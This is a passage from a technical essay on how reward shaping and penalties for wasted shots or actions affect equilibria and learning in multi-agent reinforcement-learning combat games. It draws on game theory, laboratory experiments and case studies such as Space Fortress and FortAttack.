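| 2 | −1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.090 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.081 |
| 4 (episode ends) | −1 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.729 |

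The last column sums to zero, so a guard that maximises its return has no reason to avoid the miss. The refund has to be larger than the penalty because it comes later and is discounted more. Without the refund, the potential left at the end would be minus the number of misses, which is the ordinary penalty again.

Forbes and colleagues turned this kind of refund into a general method. It takes back every added reward by the end of the episode, so that bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states don't change the best policy. In two small test environments, the method prevented agents from settling on a worse policy. If applied to a miss penalty, it would return every point the guard had lost.

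A miss penalty that permanently discourages bad shots therefore can't also be guaranteed to leave the best strategies unchanged. If the aim is to change how agents behave in the long run, the added reward must be able to change the equilibria. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) pursued this aim outside combat games in *Coordinating the Crowd*. They searched for payments, such as road tolls, that would lead self-interested agents to better collective outcomes. They didn't use potential-based incentives because those leave the set of equilibria unchanged.

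### Which equilibrium, and how fast

Two training runs with the same available equilibria can still end in different ones. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a game for two cooperating agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, the agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they pick different ones. Taking the safe option and picking the same action are both equilibria, but picking different actions isn't, because the first agent would do better by taking the safe option.

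They trained agents for 100,000 episodes, repeated each setting 100 times, and compared four reward schemes:

| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best equilibrium 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours agreeing | The best equilibrium 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours disagreeing | The safe equilibrium |
| Bonuses for entering certain states, highest for disagreeing, not potential-based | To disagree |

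The badly chosen potential kept the agents from reaching the best outcome, but only the bonuses that weren't potential-based made them disagree. The badly shaped agents settled sooner than the unshaped ones, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000, so quick convergence is a poor sign that shaping has helped.

Grześ used the same game to show why the end of the episode matters. He stopped the game after two moves and let the agents keep a large potential for disagreeing, which made disagreement a new equilibrium. By the payoffs above, a potential of more than 20 would be enough, since agents get −10 for disagreeing and 10 for agreeing.

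In a two-player zero-sum game it matters less which equilibrium the agents reach, because each side's expected return is the same in all of them. That isn't guaranteed in FortAttack, which has teams and rewards that don't sum to zero. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners whose choices are noisy tend to settle in the equilibrium that is safer when others make mistakes, even if another would give everyone a higher return. Guards who need to coordinate could settle for lower returns in this way, with or without shaping.

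A reward that cancels out can still affect learning by changing what the agent tries first. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studies learners that estimate the return from each action in each state. For these learners, shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as raising the initial estimates by Φ(s). The potential acts as an initial guess about which states are good, and a bad guess can slow learning as a good one speeds it up. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence also holds when several agents learn together, where an early difference in what one agent tries can lead all of them to a different equilibrium.

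With REINFORCE, if the potential is zero at the end of the episode, shaping changes the return that follows any action by exactly −Φ(s), where *s* is the state in which the agent acted. This is the same as subtracting a baseline of Φ(s), so a good potential reduces the noise in the updates but doesn't push the agent toward any action on average. The refunded miss penalty would therefore have no average effect, even early in training.

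The theorems reveal little about how quickly agents learn. Bahrpeyma stresses that they prove shaping is safe but not that it helps, and that Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks. For example, adding the same constant to every potential in theory only shifts the return by a constant, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which it measurably improved learning with deep networks. The theorems also describe equilibria, which agents may not reach in a whole training run. In FortAttack's published run, the lead changed several times, and knowing that the equilibria were unchanged wouldn't be enough to work out which side was ahead at any given point.

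### Potentials that change during training

A designer may not know a good potential in advance, or may want to improve it as the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential can change during learning without changing the best strategies, in both one-agent problems and games. The added reward for a step becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where *t* and *t′* are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. The sum still telescopes because the agent loses the same potential when it leaves a state as it gained when it arrived.

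Suppose a state has potential 1 when the attacker arrives, and an update raises it to 3 before the attacker leaves. Without discounting, the attacker gains 1 on arrival and must lose 1 on departure. If the program subtracts the updated potential instead, the attacker loses 3, leaving a net penalty of 2 that is unrelated to its play. When the program subtracts the potential from the time of arrival, the equilibria stay unchanged even if the potentials are random and never settle. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, though, because a starting estimate can't include later changes to the potential.

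*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that processes both images and text to help improve the potential throughout training. The method relies on Devlin and Kudenko's proof for changing potentials and on Grześ's condition that the potential be zero at the end of each episode.

Bahrpeyma's review of such methods describes a problem for the many learning programs that store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If a program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential for the state it left, the added rewards no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the correct form, but the agent's reward then changes with every later update, and the theorems don't establish how well the agent will keep up. PPO, the method used in FortAttack, largely avoids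 the problem because it learns from fresh play in each round.

Bahrpeyma also interprets the guarantee more narrowly when the potential depends on the agent's own network or memory. The proof then applies to a larger problem whose state includes that network or memory, so it doesn't establish that the best policies of the original game are unchanged. Designers can avoid this difficulty by fixing the potential before training, but they then have to guess a good one.

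## Why can a penalty on one side change what the other side does?

A miss penalty isn't potential-based, so it can change the equilibria of a game. In a simple game of attack and defence, it can lead the other side to attack more while the penalised side fires exactly as often as before.

### A firing game

This game is an illustration, with payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A guard fires or holds fire, and at the same moment an attacker approaches or waits. A shot always hits an approaching attacker and never hits a waiting one. The guard's penalty for a miss is *c*.

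| | Guard fires | Guard holds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker approaches | Guard +1, attacker −1 | Guard −1, attacker +1 |
| Attacker waits | Guard −*c*, attacker 0 | Both 0 |

If *c* is above zero, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so the equilibrium must be mixed. If the attacker always approaches, the guard should always fire, which makes waiting better for the attacker. If the attacker always waits, the guard should hold fire to avoid the penalty, which makes approaching better again.

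A player is only willing to mix two actions if they have the same expected return. Suppose the attacker approaches with probability *a*. The guard's expected returns are:

Fire: *a* − *c*(1 − *a*)

Hold: −*a*

These are equal when *a* = *c*/(2 + *c*). If the guard fires with probability *f*, approaching gives the attacker (1 − *f*) − *f* = 1 − 2*f* and waiting gives 0, so the attacker is indifferent when *f* = ½.

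| Guard's miss penalty | Attacker approaches | Guard fires | Breaches | Wasted shots | Guard's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 50% | 2.4% | 47.6% | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.20 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% | −0.33 |

A breach happens when the attacker approaches and the guard holds. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 makes breaches seven times as common, although the guard fires just as often. Wasted shots also become rarer, but only because the attacker approaches more often, so more of the guard's shots hit. A designer who monitors wasted shots could easily conclude, wrongly, that the guard has become more careful.

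The attacker's expected return is 0 at every penalty, because half of its approaches succeed and half end in its death. The guard's losses in the last column come entirely from miss penalties. The higher penalty therefore produces more fighting and more breaches, but doesn't change the ratio of breaches to kills.

With no penalty, firing is never worse for the guard than holding fire, so the guard can fire constantly and the attacker does best to stay away. The guards in FortAttack fire continuously, which makes sense in a game close to this one.

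### Why the guard's penalty changes the attacker's behaviour

The guard's penalty appears only in the guard's payoffs, so it can't affect the firing rate that makes the attacker indifferent, which stays at one half. But the penalty makes firing less attractive to the guard, who will remain willing to fire half the time only if the chance that the attacker is really coming rises.

Rasmusen (2005) points out the same oddity in a textbook game between a government, which decides whether to give aid, and a pauper, who decides whether to work. To find the government's best choice, one differentiates its payoff and sets the result to zero, which gives 5 × (probability of working) − 1 = 0. This equation determines how often the pauper works, 20% of the time, but not how often the government should give aid.

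Neither player has to work out the other's payoffs for this to happen. Attackers do better by waiting if guards fire more than half the time, and by approaching if guards fire less than half the time. Trial and error can push both sides toward the same mixture, though they may not settle there.

### Penalising the attacker instead

The same calculation works for a penalty on attackers, with the roles swapped. The attacker now fires or holds, and the guard either leaves cover to gain ground or stays put. A guard that leaves cover loses 1 if the attacker fires and gains 1 if it doesn't, and the attacker's payoffs are the opposite. The attacker's miss penalty is *d*. The attacker then fires half the time whatever *d* is, and the guard leaves cover with probability *d*/(2 + *d*).

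Suppose the two sides play both games, and neither game affects the other:

| Guard's penalty | Attacker's penalty | Breaches by attackers | Successful advances by guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.4% | 16.7% |

The guards benefit when their own penalty is small and the attackers' penalty is large. They advance successfully seven times as often as attackers break in, and their expected return over both games is −0.05, compared with −0.33 for the attackers. Deka and Sycara reported an effect in the same direction for FortAttack. But the guards' advantage here comes from gaining ground and avoiding penalties. They also die more often, because half of their advances fail. Without the penalties, the two sides would still be even.

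The table also shows why it matters which side's penalty differed in the FortAttack runs that the attackers won. In this game, lowering the attackers' penalty to 0.1 leaves breaches at 2.4%, while raising the guards' penalty to 1 increases them to 16.7%. FortAttack may work differently, because a dead guard there also makes the fort easier to reach, which the two separate games leave out.

### Tsebelis on penalties and policing

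The best-known version of this argument is about speeding. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, criticised the standard economic view that larger fines reduce crime. On that view, a driver weighs the gain from speeding against the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting the police, and treats that chance like the chance of rain. But unlike the weather, the police respond to what drivers do, patrolling more when people speed and less when they don't. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

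In his game, drivers speed or obey, and police enforce the law or don't. Police prefer to enforce only when drivers are speeding, because patrols are costly. The equilibrium rate of speeding is:

cost of a pointless patrol ÷ (cost of a pointless patrol + benefit of catching a speeder)

This formula doesn't include the fine. If the fine goes up, drivers slow down at first, the police notice and patrol less, and drivers speed up again. Drivers end up speeding as often as before, and the only lasting change is fewer patrols. Tsebelis derived the same result for rewarding people who obey, and concluded that reducing violations requires changing the payoffs of the police.

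The firing game has the same structure, with the guard as the police and the attacker as the driver. A wasted shot, which costs *c*, corresponds to a pointless patrol. Firing at an approaching attacker improves the guard's result by 2, from −1 to +1. Tsebelis's formula then gives *c*/(*c* + 2), which is the attacker's approach rate found earlier. A miss penalty for guards is like a higher cost for pointless patrols, so it leads to more attacks.

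Increasing the attacker's penalty for being hit can also let more attackers through. Suppose the attacker loses 3 instead of 1 when a shot hits it. If the guard's miss penalty is 1, the attacker still approaches 33.3% of the time, but the guard now needs to fire only 25% of the time to keep the attacker indifferent. Breaches therefore rise from 16.7% to 25%.

Tsebelis argued that the result doesn't require perfectly rational players. He reached the same equilibrium when players don't know each other's payoffs and when both sides switch to whichever action has been giving them better results. His empirical support was weaker. He cited a 1978 review that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, which doesn't show that penalties have no effect.

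### When the argument fails

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) replied in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the result holds only under narrow conditions. It fails if the policy-maker moves first. If both sides move at once, it holds only when they choose between separate options and the changes in payoffs are small enough.

Moving first can matter a great deal in the firing game. Suppose the miss penalty is 1 and the guard commits to a firing rate, which the attacker sees before choosing whether to approach. If the attacker loses 1 when hit, the guard does best to fire slightly less than half the time, say 49%. The attacker then always approaches, and the guard loses only 0.02 on average because it never wastes a shot. If the guard fired 51% of the time, the attacker would stay away, but the guard would lose an average of 0.51 in miss penalties. If the attacker instead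 loses 3 when hit, the guard does better to fire 26% of the time, which keeps the attacker away and limits the guard's average loss to 0.26.

In this example, a larger loss for attackers reduces their approaches from 100% to 0%, whereas it had no effect when both sides chose at once. The miss penalty also has a bad side effect here. At the lower loss, the guard prefers an attacker that breaks in 51% of the time to one that never comes.

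Tsebelis had considered a police force that moves first and thought his result would still hold. He reasoned that if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding and the police would want to cut back. His argument assumes they are free to do so. This assumption fits better in self-play, where both sides keep adjusting and neither can commit for long, than when one side trains against saved opponents, as the stronger guards did in FortAttack's ensemble training.

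The other conditions also matter for learned agents. If drivers choose how fast to go, and not just whether to speed, a larger fine can change their speed. And if the fine is smaller than the gain from speeding, drivers will always speed, even when they are certain to meet the police, instead of mixing the two choices. FortAttack's agents choose from a short list of actions at each step, but over a whole episode they can approach by many routes and to many distances. A penalty might change the route or distance they choose even where it wouldn't change whether they approach or wait.

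### Do people behave this way?

Economists have tested this prediction in laboratory games played for money. In an experiment Ochs published in 1995, one player chose up or down and the other chose left or right. The first player won *X* for up and left, or 1 for down and right. The second player won 1 for either of the other two combinations. In equilibrium, the first player should choose up half the time whatever *X* is, and a larger *X* should only make the second player choose right more often.

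*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reanalysed Ochs's results for *X* = 1, 4 and 9. Each version had 16 participants, who changed partners at random over 56 to 64 rounds. The second players responded in the predicted direction, but the first players also chose up more often when it paid more. For *X* = 4, *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) reports that the first players chose up 52.7%, 57.3% and 61.0% of the time in successive blocks of 16 rounds. The rate then dropped to 45.5%, but that figure covers only four rounds, too few to show that people had learned the equilibrium.

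A later experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) found a similar pattern. First players chose up in about 64% of rounds when the large prize was 90 and about 55% when it was 40. The predicted rate was 50% for both. The result for the smaller prize is uncertain because it comes from two sessions with rates of 46% and 64%.

Experiments on crime and inspection are closer to a game of attack and defence. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play as either citizens, who could steal from each other, or inspectors. A citizen gained 5 points from a theft but, if an inspector caught them, lost 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. Inspectors lost 5 points for each inspection and gained 10 for catching a thief. Half of the participants started with the low punishment and half with the high one.

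| | Predicted, low punishment | Predicted, high punishment | Observed, low punishment | Observed, high punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 50% | 50% | 54–72% | 33–52% |
| Inspection | 83% | 20% | 48–64% | 31–56% |

The observed ranges combine the middle half of the rounds in both experiments. Under Tsebelis's argument, a higher punishment should reduce inspections and leave theft unchanged. In the experiments, it reduced inspections by much less than predicted and also reduced theft.

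The closest match to a penalty on guards is an experiment that changed inspectors' incentives. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) found with 200 participants that stronger incentives to inspect led to less crime, so one side's incentives changed the other side's behaviour. The inspectors also inspected more, which the equilibrium doesn't predict. By analogy, penalising guards more for misses should encourage attacks and also make guards fire less.

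### Adding mistakes to the equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced, can account for both effects. In a Nash equilibrium, a player never chooses an action that is even slightly worse than another. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones, and each player's expected returns take the other's mistakes into account. In the usual version, the guard fires with probability:

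e^(λ*F*) / (e^(λ*F*) + e^(λ*H*))

Here *F* and *H* are the guard's expected returns from firing and holding, and λ measures how strongly its choice depends on the difference between them. At λ = 0 the guard chooses at random. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The effect on the firing game is easy to calculate. With λ = 3 for both players:

| Guard's miss penalty | Guard fires | Attacker approaches | Breaches |
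|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 20% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 59% | 37% | 15.4% |

With the small penalty, the guard fires well over half the time because an imprecise attacker approaches more often than it should. Raising the penalty now makes the guard fire less and the attacker approach more. Breaches nearly triple instead of increasing sevenfold.

The same model reproduces the pattern in Ochs's game. For *X* = 4, *Quantal response equilibria*, from the documentation for the game theory program Gambit, gives the predicted rate of choosing up as 59% at λ = 1 and 62% at λ = 2 and 3. The rate returns to 50% only as λ becomes very large. The fit isn't always good. For the first 16 rounds, Turocy's best-fitting model predicts a rate of 61.6%, but people chose up 52.7% of the time.

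Goeree and colleagues concluded that the model must also account for risk aversion. They designed a game in which each player has a safe option and a risky one. If players care only about average winnings, the second player chooses the risky option at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium. In the experiment, second players chose it only 35% of the time, and they chose the safe option more often in all six sessions. With risk aversion added, the model fitted this game and the earlier ones, with nearly the same degree of risk aversion in each.

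A good fit is only limited evidence for quantal response equilibrium. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without extra assumptions, the concept can fit any behaviour in any game of this type. The formula above is testable because it allows only one number to vary. But Goeree and colleagues needed quite different noise levels for different experiments, which they attributed partly to how the experiments scaled and paid rewards.

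The noise in learning agents' choices is often deliberate. Garrido-Merchán relates quantal response equilibrium to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards agents for keeping their choices random as well as for winning. With such agents, a penalty on one side should change both sides' behaviour.

### How learning agents respond to a new penalty

A policy-gradient learner moves toward whatever would have earned more against its current opponent, without calculating an equilibrium. In the firing game, the derivative of the guard's expected return with respect to its firing rate *f* is *a*(2 + *c*) − *c*, and the derivative of the attacker's expected return with respect to its approach rate *a* is 1 − 2*f*.

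Suppose the agents are in equilibrium with a penalty of 0.1, and the designer raises it to 1. At first the attacker still approaches only 4.8% of the time, so the guard's gradient is 3 × 0.048 − 1 ≈ −0.86. The guard starts to fire less, as most designers would expect. Once it fires less than half the time, approaching becomes profitable, and the attacker approaches more. When approaches pass 33.3%, the guard starts to fire more again, but approaches keep rising until it fires half the time. By then the attacker is approaching far more than 33.3% of the time, so the guard goes on to fire more than half the time. The attacker then approaches less, and the cycle starts again.

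If both agents adjust their probabilities directly, at the same speed and in very small steps, they go around this loop forever:

| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fires | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| Attacker approaches | 5% | 33% | 62% |
| Breaches | 2% | 17% | 40% |

The averages match the new equilibrium, but the agents never settle there. Depending on when a designer stopped training, the base could be nearly secure or attackers could get in 40% of the time. With larger steps, simple gradient learners overshoot and the loop gets wider. Neural networks won't follow this path exactly, because changing their behaviour in one state also affects it in others.

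Rauhut and Junker found similar cycles in simulations of their inspection game, where each player chose whatever was best given the average behaviour it had met so far. Without randomness in the players' choices, theft and inspection rates swung around the equilibrium, with averages close to the predicted values. A little randomness quickly reduced the swings. More randomness made theft respond to punishment, and when about half of each decision was random, the simulation matched the human results well.

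Noise may therefore help agents settle, but not at the Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán cites proofs that no learning rule in which each player adjusts without using the others' payoffs is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. The repeated lead changes in FortAttack could be such a cycle, although its agents were also discovering new tactics, which the firing game doesn't allow.

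### Which results depend on the payoffs?

When both sides mix their actions and choose at the same time, a larger miss penalty for the guard raises the attacker's approach rate in equilibrium. The size of the effect depends on the guard's other payoffs. If the guard gained 10 from a kill and lost 10 from a breach, as in the toy game, a miss penalty of 1 would give an approach rate of 4.8% instead of 33.3%. An action cost has a stronger effect than an equal miss penalty because it applies to hits as well as misses. With the original payoffs, an action cost of 1 would raise the approach rate to 50%.

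The guard's firing rate of one half depends on the attacker's payoffs. If the attacker lost 0.5 by waiting, the guard would have to fire 75% of the time to keep it indifferent between waiting and approaching, and with a miss penalty of 1, breaches would fall from 16.7% to 8.3%. If waiting were as bad as dying, approaching could never leave the attacker worse off. It could then always approach, the guard would always fire, and the miss penalty would never apply. Running out of time is as bad as dying for attackers in the toy game but not in FortAttack's published reward table, so FortAttack's attackers may have had more reason to wait.

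The guard's aim also matters. If its shots hit only 40% of the time, an attacker that approaches under constant fire still gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so it always approaches. The guard should then always fire as long as the miss penalty is below about 1.33. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 would change neither side's behaviour, but raising it past 1.33 would make the guard stop firing, because a 40% hit rate would then be too low for firing to break even.

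## When does a penalty for wasted actions stop agents acting at all?

The guard at the end of the last section hit with 40% of its shots and stopped firing once the penalty for a miss exceeded about 1.33. An agent that has only begun to learn hits far less often, so a much smaller penalty can make it stop firing before it has learned to aim.

### The break-even hit rate

Suppose a hit earns *R*, a miss costs *c*, and holding fire earns nothing. An agent that hits with probability *h* gets this from an average shot:

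*hR* − (1 − *h*)*c*

The average is zero at the break-even hit rate, *h* = *c*/(*R* + *c*). An agent that hits more often than this gains by firing, and one that hits less often does better to hold fire. If the designer penalises every shot instead of every miss, the break-even rate rises to *c*/*R*.

With a hit worth 3, two possible penalties compare like this:

| Miss penalty | Break-even hit rate | Value of a shot that hits 5% of the time | Value of a shot that hits 40% of the time |
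|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% | +0.055 | +1.14 |
| 1 | 25% | −0.80 | +0.60 |

A trained agent that hits 40% of the time gains by firing under either penalty. An untrained agent that hits 5% of the time gains a little under the small penalty and loses 0.80 per shot under the large one. Under the large penalty, the untrained agent does better by not firing, but it can only learn to aim by firing.

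A rough calculation shows how quickly the agent runs out of experience. Suppose it starts by firing on half its turns and adjusts a single firing parameter with REINFORCE, using a step size of 0.1. Each turn counts as a separate episode, and the hit rate stays at 5%. If every update equals its average, this is the position after 2,400 turns:

| Miss penalty | Firing rate by then | Shots fired | Hits |
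|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | about 1,840 | about 92 |
| 1 | 0.5% | about 77 | about 4 |

An agent can learn very little about aiming from four hits. The second agent now fires about once in 180 turns, so it would need about 3,600 more turns to score its next hit, and its firing rate is still falling. A real agent would also improve its aim along the way, and it would recover if its hit rate passed 25% before it had almost stopped firing. Otherwise it would settle into never firing.

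The value of a hit, *R*, is how much better a hit is than holding fire, which can be much less than the reward for winning. In the toy game with a miss penalty of 1, a guard that waits until the attacker is two squares away can still expect 6.88 points. A hit at three squares earns 10 points, only 3.12 more than waiting, so the break-even hit rate is 1 ÷ 4.12, or about 24%. A shot from that distance hits only 20% of the time, so the guard should wait. At one square, holding fire loses the game, so a hit gains 20 points and the guard should fire even if its chance of hitting is only 5%.

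Unequal penalties can put guards and attackers on opposite sides of this threshold. If guards lose 0.1 for each miss, attackers lose 1, and both start with a 5% hit rate, the guards have a reason to keep firing and the attackers have a reason to stop. The guards' lower penalty may have kept them firing in FortAttack, but Deka and Sycara don't give the values needed to work out either side's break-even hit rate.

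### Space Fortress

The best experimental evidence comes from Space Fortress, a game with only one learner. Psychologists developed this arcade-style game in the 1980s to study how people acquire skills. The player flies a ship around a fortress, which turns to follow the ship and shoots at it. To destroy the fortress, the player must land ten hits spaced more than a quarter of a second apart and then fire two shots in quick succession. Firing too fast before the tenth hit resets the count to zero.

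The player gains 100 points for destroying the fortress, loses 100 when the ship is destroyed, and loses 2 for every missile fired, whether or not it hits. The missile penalty is an action cost. Destroying a fortress takes about a dozen missiles, or 24 points, so a player who shoots accurately still gains about 76 points.

Agarwal, Hope and Sycara (2018), in *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress*, trained agents on this game with PPO. (Sycara later worked on FortAttack.) They changed the rewards in three ways:

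- They added 10 points for each step up in the fortress's vulnerability, which normally means for each hit.
- They clipped the rewards, cutting every positive one down to 1 and every negative one to −1, because the wide range made training unstable. After clipping, they added a bonus of 2 for destroying the fortress.
- They cut the charge per missile from 2 to 0.05.

They then took away one modification at a time, keeping the others. These are the results for the missile charge, with the matching runs that had every modification:

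| Charge per missile in training | Version of the game | Average score | Fortresses destroyed per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, clipped to 1 | Ship always faces the fortress | −5470 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Ship always faces the fortress | 2732 | 44 |
| 2, clipped to 1 | Agent has to turn the ship | −5700 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Agent has to turn the ship | 993 | 30 |

All four scores use the original points, including 2 per missile, so the lower charge in training doesn't inflate them.

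Agarwal and colleagues blame the clipping. It reduced both the 2-point penalty for firing a missile and the 100-point penalty for losing a ship to 1 point, so the agent could not tell from its rewards that dying was worse than shooting. People who played with the original 2-point penalty and no clipping destroyed about 28 fortresses a game in the easier version. Unlike the agents, they knew the rules beforehand, but their results suggest that the original penalty wasn't too high in itself.

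The penalty also applied to missiles that hit, which made the clipped version even harsher. A hit that made the fortress more vulnerable earned 1 point, but firing the missile lost 1, so the shot gained nothing. The break-even hit rate was 100%, compared with 5% at the lower penalty. Over a whole attack, ten hits and the final 3 points add up to 13, while firing twelve missiles loses 12, leaving a net gain of 1 point that a single wasted missile cancels.

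The agents in this experiment may not have stopped firing. The paper reports only that they failed to learn a strategy. An agent could score −5470 by losing about 55 ships without firing, or by firing about 2,700 missiles without losing a ship.

Agents did stop firing in the same researchers' other paper on the game, *Challenges of Context and Time in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The penalty for firing was only 0.05, but the agents got no reward for hits. Their only other rewards were 1 point for destroying the fortress and −1 for losing the ship. The researchers watched the agents play and saw that those trained with PPO and with A2C, another policy-gradient method, "just learned to stop firing". None of these agents destroyed a fortress.

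The 0.05 penalty was high for this reward scheme. The paper used a discount factor of 0.99, and agents made 30 decisions a second. By a rough calculation that ignores the missiles' flight time, the point for destroying the fortress is worth about 0.44 when discounted to the moment the agent fires its first missile, and the penalties for the dozen missiles total about 0.40. Even a perfect attack gains little, and an untrained agent almost never completes one, so each shot it fired just reduced its reward.

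When Agarwal and colleagues added 1 point for each hit and a penalty of 1 for resetting the count, the PPO agents learned to fire at the fortress. They still destroyed only about one per game because they hadn't learned the timing. Under the same 0.05 penalty for firing, agents didn't fire when hits brought no reward but fired steadily when each hit brought 1 point. A designer can't judge a penalty without knowing how much reward a shot brings at the agent's current level of skill.

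These experiments are limited because they give only one average score for each setting, with no measure of how much results varied between training runs. They also compare only two missile penalties, which differ by a factor of 20 after clipping. The fortress doesn't learn, so it can't exploit an agent that has stopped shooting.

### The PyReason grid game

Designers of another combat game noticed agents avoiding fights, though they didn't test this experimentally. Mukherji, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, built a small war game to test PyReason, their logic-based simulator. Two teams start from bases on an eight-by-eight grid with mountains that block movement and bullets. One team learns, while the other follows a script that shoots until it runs out of ammunition and otherwise mostly heads for the enemy base. Each agent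 has three bullets, and a team wins by reaching the enemy base or shooting every opponent.

| Event | Final reward |
|---|---|
| Win or loss | +250 or −250 |
| Shooting an opponent | +400 |
| Being shot | −200 |
| Unsafe or illegal action, such as moving into a mountain | −200 |
| Invalid action, such as firing an empty gun | −10 |
| Any valid action | −2 |

The team changed two of these values after reading the simulator's logs, which list every rule that fires at each step. Higher penalties for firing an empty gun had made agents avoid shooting altogether, so the team lowered this penalty to 10. When the penalty for being shot was 400, the agent hid behind the mountains instead of trying to win. Lowering it to 200 produced what Mukherji and colleagues call a more balanced policy.

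The penalty for firing an empty gun probably stopped the agent from firing a loaded one because it couldn't tell the difference. In the game with one agent per side, the agent observes both agents' positions, the number of enemy bullets in flight and the position of the nearest bullet, but not its own ammunition. So firing sometimes brings a large penalty for no reason the agent can see.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts to fire in some position come when the gun is empty. Counting only the 400 reward for a hit, loaded shots would have to hit 50% of the time to offset a penalty of 200, but only 2.5% of the time to offset a penalty of 10. The 200 is just an example, because the paper doesn't give the higher values that the team tried.

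Similar arithmetic applies to the penalty for being shot, although it isn't a penalty for wasted actions. With a penalty of 400, an agent loses as much reward when it is shot as it gains when it shoots its opponent, so it has to win more than half of its duels to gain reward from fighting on average. With a penalty of 200, it has to win more than a third. An agent that is still learning to dodge and aim could easily have a win rate between those figures.

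Both remarks are useful to designers, but they aren't controlled comparisons. Mukherji and colleagues report no win rates or shot counts before and after the changes, and they don't say whether they repeated the training runs or changed anything else at the same time.

### MiniHedgemony

When both sides are learning, one side's inaction should help the other. As the previous section showed, an attacker does better to approach when the guard fires less. But if both sides become passive, neither punishes the other's inaction.

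Wang and Soatto report this kind of passivity in *MiniHedgemony*, the Stanford course project mentioned earlier. Their game simplifies Hedgemony, a wargame from the research organisation RAND in which players divide limited defence resources between competing needs. An attacker and a defender choose their moves at the same time for 20 turns, and neither sees the full situation. The agents use PPO with a form of memory that lets them take earlier turns into account.

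Each side first trained for 150 million steps against an opponent that followed hand-written rules. The two sides then took turns learning in a league, where each played against saved versions of the other. To measure progress, Wang and Soatto matched every saved attacker against every saved defender and calculated Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses.

With native rewards, training worked well, and later versions consistently beat earlier ones. Over about 50 generations, the attackers rose from below 300 to nearly 1600 Elo, and the defenders from about 1000 to nearly 2000. Wang and Soatto call this setting "symmetric", meaning that it uses the game's own scoring, not that it penalises both sides equally.

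They also tried two additions to the native reward. The loss-averse version penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and the action-cost version discouraged unnecessary or high-cost actions. In both, agents explored less, and more games ran out of time. In some failed runs, both sides protected their scores and avoided engagements that could lower them.

Wang and Soatto think the additions rewarded caution twice, since Hedgemony already rewards players for saving resources and preparing for uncertainty. This is plausible, and a penalty for missed shots would also reward caution twice in a game with limited ammunition.

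Agents can also find it hard to leave passive play once it sets in. *GameSmith* (2026), a study of self-play on automatically generated games, discusses the related worry that agents drift into draws and lose their learning signal. If every available action leads to the same return, the average policy update is zero. An action cost makes this worse. If a game will time out with the same result whether an agent acts or waits, the agent has no reason to prefer either under native rewards, but with an action cost every update pushes it toward waiting.

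The project is still weak evidence about penalties. Wang and Soatto don't give the size of the action penalty or of the extra penalty for losses, or make clear whether both sides faced the same ones. They had planned to compare behaviour only between settings in which later agents reliably beat earlier ones, and the altered rewards never met that condition. They therefore report the breakdown in training as their finding, not a difference between two stable strategies.

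Some of the instability might also come from the learning method. Even without the added rewards, one version of the training improved, collapsed and only partly recovered. Adding a penalty for moving too far from a saved policy fixed this collapse. A good test of the action penalty would use several sizes, including very small ones, and repeat each run with the stable method.

### Small penalties in shooter bots

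Older work on shooting games shows that agents can keep firing under a penalty, for various reasons. Lample and Chaplot's first Doom agents fired at will, in case an enemy walked into the line of fire. The agents kept firing when the penalty for using ammunition was small, but never fired when it was large.

They suspected that the agents couldn't reliably detect enemies. The break-even calculation supports this. Suppose a hit is worth 3, an enemy is visible a quarter of the time, and shots hit 40% of the time when an enemy is visible and never otherwise. An agent that can't detect enemies sees only the average hit rate of 10%:

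| | Miss penalty below 0.33 | Between 0.33 and 2 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that can't detect enemies | Always fires | Never fires | Never fires |
| Agent that can detect enemies | Fires only at enemies | Fires only at enemies | Never fires |

For the first agent, no penalty produces careful shooting. For the second, almost any moderate penalty does.

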